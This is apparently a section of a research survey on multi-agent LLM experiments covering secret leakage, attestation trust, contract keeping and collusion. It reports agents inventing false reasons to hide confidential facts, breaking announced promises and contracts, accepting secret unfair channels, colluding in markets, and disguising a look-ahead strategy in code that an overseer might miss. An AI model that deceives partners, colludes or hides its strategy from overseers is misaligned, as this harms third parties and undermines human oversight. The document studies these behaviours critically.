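Agents with different principals have a stronger reason to keep secrets. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has 100 scenarios in which two such agents get 20 turns to produce something together, such as a schedule or a table. Each agent has private notes and a rule about what it must not reveal. Four models each played both roles, and all 16 pairings ran every scenario, for a total of 1,600 conversations. A language model judged whether the agents had met every requirement of the task and whether their messages had broken a privacy rule. The table groups the results by the model that started the conversation, because that model affected the outcome more than its partner did.

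| Model that started | Task completed, no privacy rules | Task completed, with privacy rules | Task completed and rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.0% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 19.8% |

Park and colleagues conclude that privacy rules substantially degrade collaboration, but the share of tasks completed fell only for the two stronger models, by about 10 percentage points. The two weaker models completed slightly more. The average share of requirements met, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, fell by 3 to 8 points for all four. Small differences deserve little weight, because at least one row of the published results contains an error. When Qwen3-32B started and GPT-5.1 was its partner, the pair reportedly completed 64 per cent of tasks and kept the rules in 71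 per cent, but did both in only 30 per cent, which is impossible because the first two figures imply an overlap of at least 35 per cent.

In 75 per cent of 720 cases where agents seriously broke a rule, the first breach came within three turns. Other agents were too cautious. In 35 of 100 failed tasks that the researchers examined, an agent had blanked out details that its partner needed. In 41, an agent had changed or invented facts instead of saying that it could not reveal the real ones.

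Invented facts could be especially harmful to the hauliers. Suppose A has 9 tonnes free, B has 7 and C has only 3. Together they can carry 19 tonnes, which is too little for a 20-tonne load. If C's agent is not allowed to reveal its real figure and says 6 instead, the total will appear to be 22 and the firms will accept an order that they cannot deliver. A secure sum would remove this reason for inventing a figure, because the firms would learn the total without C revealing its own capacity.

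### How secrets travel through larger groups

An agent that is allowed to know a secret may pass it to one that isn't. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) adapted 485 scenarios from *AgentLeak* for groups of up to ten agents. They tracked one private value in each scenario and counted a leak when it reached anyone not permitted to have it. Testing each scenario with six group shapes and three levels of attack gave 8,730 test cases. The table shows how often the value reached an agent they had added to the original pair.

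| Shape of the group | Value reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| A coordinator and one worker | 0%, as there are no added agents |
| A coordinator and six workers | 34–39% |
| Four, seven or ten equals | 43–48% |
| A hierarchy of seven | 50–52% |

The increase from 0 to 52 per cent exaggerates the effect of shape, because the pair had no added agents to leak to. The differences among the larger groups are smaller, and a group of ten equals leaked no more than a group of four. Shape mainly affected who received the value, since the chance that it leaked to anyone stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 per cent for every shape.

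The choice of model mattered more. Across the larger groups, the value reached an added agent in 57 to 66 per cent of runs with GPT-5-mini, but in only 9 to 12 per cent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The software connecting the agents also mattered. In a hierarchy built with AutoGen, the value reached an added agent 34 per cent of the time when at least one added agent was one step from the agent that first held it, but only 2.8 per cent when all were further away. In LangGraph, greater distance did not reduce the spread. A likely reason is that AutoGen's agents must repeat a value in each new message, whereas LangGraph keeps a shared record that later agents can read.

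Agents disclosed the value in 26 per cent of turns when another agent asked them to confirm a guess, compared with at most 3 per cent of other turns. A rival's agent might therefore learn more by asking "so you have about six tonnes free on Thursday?" than by asking an open question.

### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose haulier C has three agents that answer enquiries. One tells a rival that C owns five lorries, each able to carry 6 tonnes. Another says that four lorries are fully booked on Thursday. The third confirms that none is in for repair. The rival now knows that C has one idle lorry, with room for 6 tonnes, on Thursday. Each agent obeyed its instruction not to reveal C's spare capacity, and a filter searching for that figure would have passed all three answers. This leakage by composition resembles the output leakage from repeated secure computations, except that the answers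 come from different agents.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) used 119 scenarios to test whether an attacker could uncover a secret by combining answers from several agents. Each agent held a table that was harmless by itself. In one example, the tables linked customer numbers to names, customers to purchases, and products to health conditions. Together they revealed that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring his heart at home. The researchers gave an attacking agent a correct plan of what to ask each agent, and counted the secret as leaked if the attacker's final answer was right. They also included harmless questions that required combining answers in the same way, to see whether a defence would block honest users.

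In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of secrets protected and the second is the percentage of harmless tasks completed.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step before answering | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| Also consult a list of sensitive combinations | 36 / 76 | 34 / 67 | 76 / 64 |
| Also consult a record of past questions | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
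| Also estimate what the questioner knows and wants | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| Take several votes from one agent and refuse if any objects | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
| Pool the agents' records and refuse if any agent objects | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave attackers the secret exactly as often as they gave honest users a correct answer. Only GPT-5 distinguished between attackers and honest users without further help. Estimating the questioner's aims protected far more secrets but also blocked more honest users. Pooling records gave the best balance for Gemini 2.5 Pro and came close to the best for the other two models.

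Pooling works if all the agents belong to C, but to pool theirs, agents of rival hauliers would have to show one another their customers' enquiries, which may be confidential. They could pool the enquiries through secure computation instead, but judging whether a combination is sensitive would probably require a language model, and running one under secure computation is still very slow.

The attacker started with a correct plan, so these results show what a well-informed attacker could learn, not how often secrets leak this way. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for accidental leaks in ordinary runs, checking 172,949 pairs of agents, and found no pair whose combined information revealed a secret that neither agent already had. Leakage by composition may therefore require someone who knows where the pieces are and is looking for the secret, which a competitor's agent has a motive to do.

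### What protects secrets, and at what cost

Other defences try to stop agents from sending private information or to remove it from their messages. The first four rows below come from El Yagoubi and colleagues, who tested defences on smaller sets of scenarios, so the starting rates differ from those above. The last two come from Ogundoyin and Ikram, who counted each appearance of a private value instead of whole runs. Percentages in different rows are therefore not always comparable.

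| Defence | Leaks before and after | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to protect private data | Final answers 48% → 19%; messages and memory 31% → 29% | Not reported |
| Separate roles for agents | Final answers 48% → 22%; messages and memory 31% → 28% | Not reported |
| Filter on final answers | Final answers 48% → 1%; messages and memory 31% → 31% | Not reported |
| Filter on messages and memory | Messages and memory 31.5% → 2.4% | Tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9% |
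| Remove every private item found | 96.7% → 28.3% | 20.5% of permitted information got through |
| Remove only what the recipient may not see | 96.7% → 29.3% | 94.1% of permitted information got through |

A filter on final answers protected them nearly perfectly but had no effect on messages between agents. Filtering those messages as well lowered task success by about 5 percentage points. Forbidding agents to share any sensitive data lowered it much more. Agents completed only 35 to 65 per cent of tasks in the 50 scenarios run under that rule.

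The filter that reduced leaks to 2.4 per cent had a list of the private fields in each scenario, which real filters often lack. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filters had to find the private values themselves. Of the leaks that remained under recipient-specific cleaning, 95.5 per cent were values that their detector had missed. The cleaning left 18 per cent of names and addresses exposed, but 56 per cent of facts that are private because of their meaning, such as a legal strategy. A haulier's account number, for example, would be much easier to find than the statement "our biggest client has just left". AgentCrypt avoids this search by using policies that somebody has to write.

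The large apparent advantage of cleaning messages separately for each recipient, rather than removing everything, comes from only 10 of the 405 test scenarios. The other 395 contained nothing that an agent was permitted to share. A simpler rule, which listed the fields that agents could share regardless of recipient, did almost as well. It left 29.8 per cent of private values exposed and let all the permitted information through. The experiment therefore supports keeping a list of permissions, but it is weak evidence for tailoring the list to each recipient.

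Explicit privacy instructions help agents follow the rules. When Park and colleagues removed them from their agents' prompts, the share of conversations in which the agents followed the rules fell by 14 percentage points. Telling agents to reason step by step about privacy brought no further improvement.

### How far to trust the measurements

All these studies use invented people and companies, so nobody loses money or reputation when an agent reveals private information. Agents may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in real use.

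Most of the studies use a language model to find leaks, because agents tend to paraphrase. In *AgentLeak*, the judging model caught 82 per cent of the leaks found. An expert agreed with 94 of 100 sampled detections, so the judge seems reliable for fairly direct disclosures. It is less clear that such judges can recognise subtle ones. When Ogundoyin and Ikram searched for secrets that someone could reconstruct from indirect evidence, their judge flagged 550 cases, and a manual check rejected them all.

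*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain for a user and does not rely on models as judges. The opponent follows a fixed program, and the secrets are distinctive enough for ordinary software to recognise. This makes the scoring repeatable, though a scripted opponent is less inventive than a real one. The results also show that reaching an agreement does not prove that an agent represented its user faithfully.

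### Models of late 2026

*AgentLeak* tested models from 2024, which developers have since replaced. Some newer models keep secrets much better, but others hardly keep them at all. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models in 24 simulated work group chats. A written policy forbade the agent to post certain details from a confidential record, and an attacker posing as a colleague tried to obtain them. One model never posted a protected detail, GLM 5.2 did so in 0.6 per cent of runs, and the worst model did so in 99.4 per cent. GLM 5.2 had looked up protected data in 64 per cent of its runs, so in most runs it withheld details it had read. Four attackers working together did no better than one with the same total budget.

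*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 4,410 two-agent situations. Models that shared more of what a task required also shared more of what they should have withheld, and leakage rose up to threefold when conversations grew from one turn to six. The paper calls the link between useful sharing and leakage a structural feature of current agents, but its models came from the older Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), agents using Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 generally combined high task success with relatively low leakage, which is a reason to doubt that the link is structural. Even so, the same model leaked more in some agent software than in others, and repeating a task exposed leaks that a single run had missed.

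A model can also keep a secret by deceiving its partners. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which Alice and Carol have each told a friend in confidence that they will not work with Bob, who has harassed them. One of the two must join him on a project. Their agents have to use the company's chat to decide which one, while another agent keeps asking for reasons. The researchers ran each of seven open-weight models ten times at each of three levels of instruction, which gave 140 agents per level.

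| Instruction about confidentiality | Agents that revealed the objection to Bob | Agents that gave false or misleading reasons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 59% |
| Do not reveal or hint at private matters | 29% | 76% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 69% |

Instructions alone reduced disclosure almost to zero, but more agents misled their colleagues. Some claimed that Alice was well prepared for the other project when they had read that she wasn't. Adding "never lie" to the strongest instruction did not reduce false claims. Under the middle instruction, only 16 of 70 runs ended with both projects properly staffed, because usually neither agent would give way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested separately, made outright false claims less often, Claude in 4 of 20 cases and GPT in 2 of 20. These results all come from a single scenario, and Taraz and colleagues do not claim that the rates would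 hold elsewhere.

The agents were under pressure to lie because anyone who refused the project had to explain why. A secure computation could take each person's objections privately and return only the assignments, so nobody would need an excuse, but at least one of Alice and Carol would still have to work with Bob.

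## Experiments on trusting guarantees and commitments

In the theory of sealed bargaining, an inventor's agent explains its whole idea because the trusted execution environment (TEE) will delete everything if there is no deal. But a language model cannot observe what kind of machine it is running on. It has only the text it is given, so how freely it shares the idea depends on how it treats claims about the hardware.

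### Claims and attestations

In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models act for an inventor. Each model read a summary of the sealed-bargaining theory, including a warning that real TEEs are imperfect. A buyer's agent then asked for the full technical details, and the model wrote one reply. A judging model scored the reply from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (every proprietary detail disclosed). The experiment tested each model on ten inventions under four conditions, with five repeats, for 2,000 runs in total.

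| Information given to the inventor's agent | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| There is no TEE and messages may leak | 0.303 |
| The agent is in a TEE, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| The agent is in a TEE, and an attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| The agent is in a TEE, but the attestation check fails | 0.091 |

An unverified claim to be using a trusted execution environment (TEE) raised disclosure by almost half, and a passing attestation added very little. When attestation failed, all ten models disclosed less than they did with no TEE. That seems sensible, since a machine that falsely claims to use a TEE is more suspicious than one that makes no claim.

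The small average effect of a passing check hides large differences. Seven models disclosed more than they had on a bare claim, and three disclosed less. These six show the range:

| Model | No TEE | Claim only | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
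| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to what the theory recommends. GPT-5.2 disclosed nearly everything after a pass, but it disclosed almost as much when the buyer made only an unverified claim, so a buyer could get the secret by lying about the hardware. Claude Opus 4.6 revealed little in any condition, which is safe but gives a buyer little reason to pay.

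Bottazzi and Park summarise each model's behaviour with an attestation reliance index, which divides the change in disclosure caused by a passing attestation by the combined size of that change and the change caused by the bare claim. A value near 1 means the model responds to the attestation and hardly at all to the claim, a value near 0 means it responds mainly to the claim, and a negative value means a passing attestation reduces disclosure. For GPT-4o, the claim raised disclosure from 0.629 to 0.750, a change of 0.121, and a passing attestation lowered it to 0.219, a change of −0.531. The index is therefore −0.531 / (0.121 + 0.531), or about −0.81. Grok 3 has the highest index, 0.97, because the bare claim had almost no effect on it, but it disclosed little even after a passing attestation, so a high index doesn't mean that an agent will share enough to close a deal.

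Surprisingly, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed nothing in more than half of their runs after a passing safety check. They may have distrusted the attestation, or used their only reply to report that the check had passed and invite the next question. The disclosure score can't distinguish between these explanations.

Bottazzi and Park acknowledge that disclosure is only an indirect measure of belief. An agent might believe that the room is sealed and still withhold details as a bargaining tactic, especially in its first message. The experiment also didn't use a real TEE; the attestation was a few lines of text from a simulated tool. Repeating the experiment in a real TEE would be difficult because nobody outside could read the replies to score them.

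The prompt told agents to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leakage, which left the decision to them. An inventor could instead have ordinary software check the attestation before giving the agent the secret, and then instruct the agent to explain everything. This arrangement, which the experiment did not test, would also protect against a forged message saying that the check had passed.

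An earlier trial prompted the study. Bottazzi and Park had language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. In one version, the players negotiated in a sealed setting that would reveal nothing unless they reached a formal pact. The researchers expected more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. The researchers suspect that the models didn't understand how well the setting protected them. They give no figures for the comparison, and other explanations are possible. For example, players who lose the record of a failed negotiation may find it harder to build trust over several turns.

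### Programs that language models write

An agent can also let others check its intentions by showing them the program that will choose its moves. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tested whether language models understand such programs. The models were given 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when random strings replaced the names in the code. Models made more mistakes on programs that involved chance.

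The researchers then had the open-weight model Kimi-K2 write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. Each pair of agents played ten matches. Between matches, each agent saw the opponent's last program and could rewrite its own. During a match, each program could also read the opponent's current code. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score cooperatively, some to use deception where it helped, and some only to maximise their score.

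The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other, since a judging model classed only 9.9 per cent of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The language model apparently studied the opponent between matches, then wrote a program that mostly reacted to moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and converged on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the Coin Game, they grew steadily more complex until the last match, when they became slightly simpler.

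Agents with deceptive instructions tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote programs meant to mislead, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. All three kinds of agent generally did best against cooperative agents, which lost some points to exploitation, but not many. When the researchers simulated populations in which successful types spread, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable.

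One deceptive agent showed that code can hide a strategy even when others can read it. The agent had worked out its opponent's fixed rule for choosing coins, so it could predict the opponent's next step. It planned to hide this look-ahead behind a decoy function, bland names and a comment describing an ordinary heuristic. The finished program contained the look-ahead but disguised it only with the bland names. An overseer could have found it by reading the code carefully, but might have missed it in a hurry.

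A separate test addressed the complaint that programs which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are too fragile. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the two programs in each pair independently, with instructions to cooperate if the other program looked similar enough. Across ten pairs playing 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

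These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about whether reading code caused the cooperation. The instructions for the similarity test also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat, and two programs that did this would cooperate without reading each other's code. All the games had at least ten rounds, so players could punish defection in later rounds. The experiments therefore did not test the theory's most striking claim, that open programs can cooperate in a single encounter.

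### Promises without enforcement

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that AI agents may treat promises as less binding than humans do, which would make cryptographic guarantees more valuable. Experiments with unenforced promises give this some support, though they don't compare agents with humans.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put groups of five agents through ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then acted. The same model could be honest in one game and not in another. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where everyone's reward depended on the least effort anyone made, but broke 62 per cent of them in a game where one volunteer had to give up some reward for the whole group. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6 per cent in a game about going to a bar that is fun only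 when it is less than half full. Where agents broke their word most often, they had already described the breach in their private plans more than 90 per cent of the time.

Some broken announcements did no harm. In a game where diners split the bill, Llama agents said they would order expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, which left them all better off than if they had ordered selfishly. Counting broken announcements can therefore overstate how much agents exploit each other.

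*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) tested newer models in a setting closer to business. Models playing a customer and a caterer negotiated a contract in prose, then carried it out over 11 simulated weeks of payments and deliveries, with nobody to enforce it. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the deals left at least one party worse off than if there had been no deal.

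The researchers tested whether the models would keep a contract by giving them ready-made contracts and a partner that complied until the model cheated. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 per cent of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. As caterers, Claude Opus 5 broke it in 42 per cent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29 per cent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16 per cent. A program designed to comply broke the contract in about 3 per cent of games. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not make the models more reliable.

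The models had instructions to maximise their own gains, so this is roughly what economic theory predicts. Telling them not to be the first to cheat, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to between 3 and 13 per cent, but the models also earned less. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated as a customer, it earned only about 6 per cent more than the compliant program. A deposit larger than the final payment should remove the temptation to withhold that payment, provided somebody can verify the deliveries.

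### Agents that choose their own commitments

Other experiments provide enforcement and let agents decide what to enforce. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where each player gains by being selfish but all would gain if everyone cooperated. In some versions, each agent proposed a contract under which players would pay each other depending on their moves. In others, each proposed a mediator, a public program that moves on behalf of any player that delegates to it. Unlike the trusted mediator in cryptography, this program does not handle secrets. The agents voted on the proposals and could then accept or ignore the winner.

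| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with extended histories of past dealings | 23% |
| New partners, with only the partner's own history | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator chosen by vote | 70% |
| Contract chosen by vote | 80% |

Proposals were not always sound. In a game about trusting a partner with an investment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote contracts that made cooperation worthwhile for both sides 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models. Voting compensated for this, because one good proposal was often enough. Weaker models also made poor use of good arrangements. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best move, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

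The form of a contract matters too. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two copies of a model crossed a coloured board and needed each other's chips to pay for some squares. When agents merely promised to pay for a partner's later moves, they failed to pay 32 per cent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model.

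Without a contract, both players finished in 61 per cent of games on boards where each needed the other. The figure was 79 per cent when a program enforced a contract, but 46 per cent when a language model instead interpreted the negotiation transcript at every move. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and neither was usually enough for both players to finish. But agents whose contracts were interpreted by a language model proposed fewer than half as many further trades as those with program-enforced contracts. They seem to have relied too heavily on an incomplete agreement. The experiments used older models and mostly one game per board, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the general pattern.

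Other ways of obtaining a commitment can work better than payment. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, each of which might withdraw for fear that the others would. Across seven models, 77 per cent of banks failed. The researchers then let depositors accept payment for leaving their money in, sign an unpaid agreement with the bank, or form a coalition. Coalitions worked best, reducing failures to 26 per cent. In a similar game about renewing loans, unpaid agreements worked best.

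Across the study's three financial games, about 30 per cent of participants committed early when the central party offered payment, compared with 57 per cent for unpaid agreements and 60 per cent for coalitions. Early commitment mattered because each withdrawal weakened the bank and gave the remaining depositors more reason to leave. The simulator enforced every commitment for its agreed term and certified every disclosure, so agents could choose what to reveal but could not lie about it. Real agents would need smart contracts, signed records or TEEs to enforce commitments and certify disclosures.

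### Writing the protocol itself

Choosing a contract is much easier than writing a cryptographic protocol, where reusing a single random number can reveal a secret. *AICrypto* (2025) found that language models scored near the maximum on multiple-choice questions about cryptography but struggled with proofs. That finding is now dated, because models discovered new attacks on cryptographic schemes in 2026.

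*ShannonProver* (2026) reports that language-model agents can do a substantial part of the work of writing computer-checked security proofs. The test cases included ChaCha20-Poly1305, a widely used encryption scheme, and the signature scheme ML-DSA. The agents needed surrounding software to supply the right context and control the search. How well they broke a large proof into manageable steps still depended strongly on the model. *CrypFormBench* (2026), which tests models in seven languages for analysing cryptographic schemes, notes that small errors can make a verification fail.

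A computer that rejects faulty proofs makes such errors much less dangerous, but it cannot check whether an agent has proved the right thing. Suppose an agent for the hauliers writes a protocol that reveals their total spare capacity, and correctly proves that it reveals nothing else. The proof would pass, even though the hauliers wanted to reveal only whether they had room for 20 tonnes. For now, it would be safer for agents to choose from a library of protocols that experts have checked, each with a plain description of what its output reveals. An agent could still choose badly, but its choice would be easier for an overseer to review than a new protocol.

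### How well the theory predicts behaviour

The theory's basic assumption, that agents respond to incentives, holds up fairly well. Almost all the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested acted selfishly when nothing rewarded cooperation, and when they cooperated under contracts and mediators, they usually gave self-interest as the reason. The customers that withheld their last payment are also consistent with this assumption. However, these agents were instructed to maximise their own gains. Agents breached less often under other instructions, which shows that a principal's wording can matter as much as the payoffs.

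It is less safe to assume that agents will find and play their best strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true valuation is always best. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other bid its exact valuation in only one trial, but its bids were close, and the right bidder won every time. These small errors did no damage, but similar errors could in a mechanism that leaves agents almost indifferent between obeying and disobeying, such as the traffic light with private signals.

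Agents may also fail to cooperate even when cooperation is provably an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues proved that contracts, mediators, repeated play and sufficiently detailed reputations can all sustain full cooperation, but agents using them achieved only 23 to 80 per cent of the possible gain. Under all four mechanisms, it is also an equilibrium for every agent to act selfishly. When the researchers simulated users switching to models that earned more, agents achieved at least 99 per cent of the possible gain with contracts, mediators or repeated play. The theory may therefore describe a mature market better than a new one, if users can tell which agents serve them well.

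The experiments give the least support to the assumption that all parties understand a guarantee in the same way. Economic models usually treat a verified fact or a binding promise as something every player recognises, but the same passing attestation led some models to disclose information and others to withhold it. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with announcements in mixed groups, where some models treated them as commitments and others as cheap talk. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Developers could reduce such misunderstandings by agreeing on a standard format that states whether a promise is enforceable and who has checked it, and by testing their agents with other companies' models before using them for real deals.

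## Experiments on collusion between agents

Agents that can make reliable deals with one another can also make deals at other people's expense. Researchers have tested whether language-model agents do this when they can talk privately, and whether bans, fines or monitoring stop them.

### Giving two agents a private channel

Agents on the same team can collude, just as rival firms can. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of agents distributed constraint optimisation problems, the kind that private scheduling algorithms solve. In one problem, each agent represents a software engineer and picks one job from a shared list. The team scores points for completing jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points if a job goes to someone unsuited to it or if two agents pick the same job. Each agent knows only its own engineer's skills and free hours, so the agents discuss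 the jobs before choosing.

Because the scoring rule is explicit, a program can find the best possible allocation and calculate how far the team fell short of it. This shortfall measures the team's loss but doesn't show which agents gained, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's regret, the extra reward it could have received by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If two partners each missed out on 1 point and the others missed out on 4 on average, the partners' advantage is 3.

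The researchers ran the tasks with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, and didn't suggest that the pair should collude. A judging model also scored the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The table shows what changed across 19 models when the pair had the channel.

| | Channel only | Channel, and an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward |
|---|---|---|
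| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have a propensity to collude when given a secret channel. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is weak evidence for this, because a channel with no effect would produce at least that many rises about a third of the time. On average, the advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The collusion score rose by 0.51, which is very unlikely to be chance. The channel therefore reliably changed what the agents said, but there is no reliable evidence that it changed what they did. GPT-4.1-mini did gain a significant advantage when tested on 50 versions of the task instead of ten, but the researchers had picked it for this test because its first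 results were high.

Even the change in conversation may be partly innocent. In one message that the researchers present as unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which job it is claiming and suggests they avoid duplicates. One of the judge's scales also counts secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so a private channel might raise the score by itself. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

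### Plans that agents did not carry out

Some agents planned to collude and then chose actions that did little to help their partners, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Pairs using Kimi K2 did this even when instructed to collude. Letting them choose their jobs first made little difference, so they were failing to take better jobs that were available. Telling agents to deceive and manipulate the rest of the team gave them a smaller advantage than telling them to maximise their joint reward.

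When given only the channel, larger models tended to gain less than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low advantage in all three simulated workplaces, even when it was told to collude. An agent's role also mattered. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

### Offering agents an unfair tool

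In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents in a four-player game accept or refuse a secret channel to another player. The standard offer described the channel as unfair to the other players, but ten of twelve models still accepted at least 98 per cent of the time. The table shows how often six of the models accepted under different wordings of the offer.

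| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral description | Ethical concerns raised | Ethical concerns and possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 62% | 33% |

The two models that refused an unfair channel accepted it when it was described neutrally, and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Someone trying to recruit an agent into a cartel is unlikely to describe the tool as unfair. But high acceptance rates don't necessarily show that models are inclined to collude. The ten models that accepted the unfair tools also accepted fair ones at least 95 per cent of the time, so they may accept almost any useful tool unless the offer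 includes a warning against it.

Four small open-weight models then played the games. In Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff and challenge each other's bluffs, partners used the channel to share their cards and agree not to challenge each other. Their challenge rate fell from 98 to 31 per cent, and their scores roughly tripled. These agents did carry out their plans, perhaps because not challenging a partner is much easier than working out how best to divide a list of jobs.

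### Bans and fines in a market

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated two firms that sell the same two products and cannot communicate. Each round, both firms decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls by 1 for every 2 extra units on sale. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. They can instead divide the market, each leaving one product almost entirely to its rival.

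The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms divided the market than competing firms would. They paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with itself and with the others, and did 90 runs under each of three regimes. One had no rules, and another added a written ban on collusion to the prompts. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions.

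| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade, all pairs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average grade, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average grade, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions "do not bind under optimisation pressure". This holds on average, but the ban seems to have helped with Grok and backfired with GPT-5 Mini. With only 15 runs per pair and regime, either difference could be partly due to chance.

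Even though they knew about the penalties, most firms didn't comply from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

Fines may not explain the whole improvement. The program also told firms every round what it was monitoring and how to return to good standing, whereas the written ban never changed. The program and the final grade also used the same measures of market division, so firms could improve their grade just by learning to pass the program's checks.

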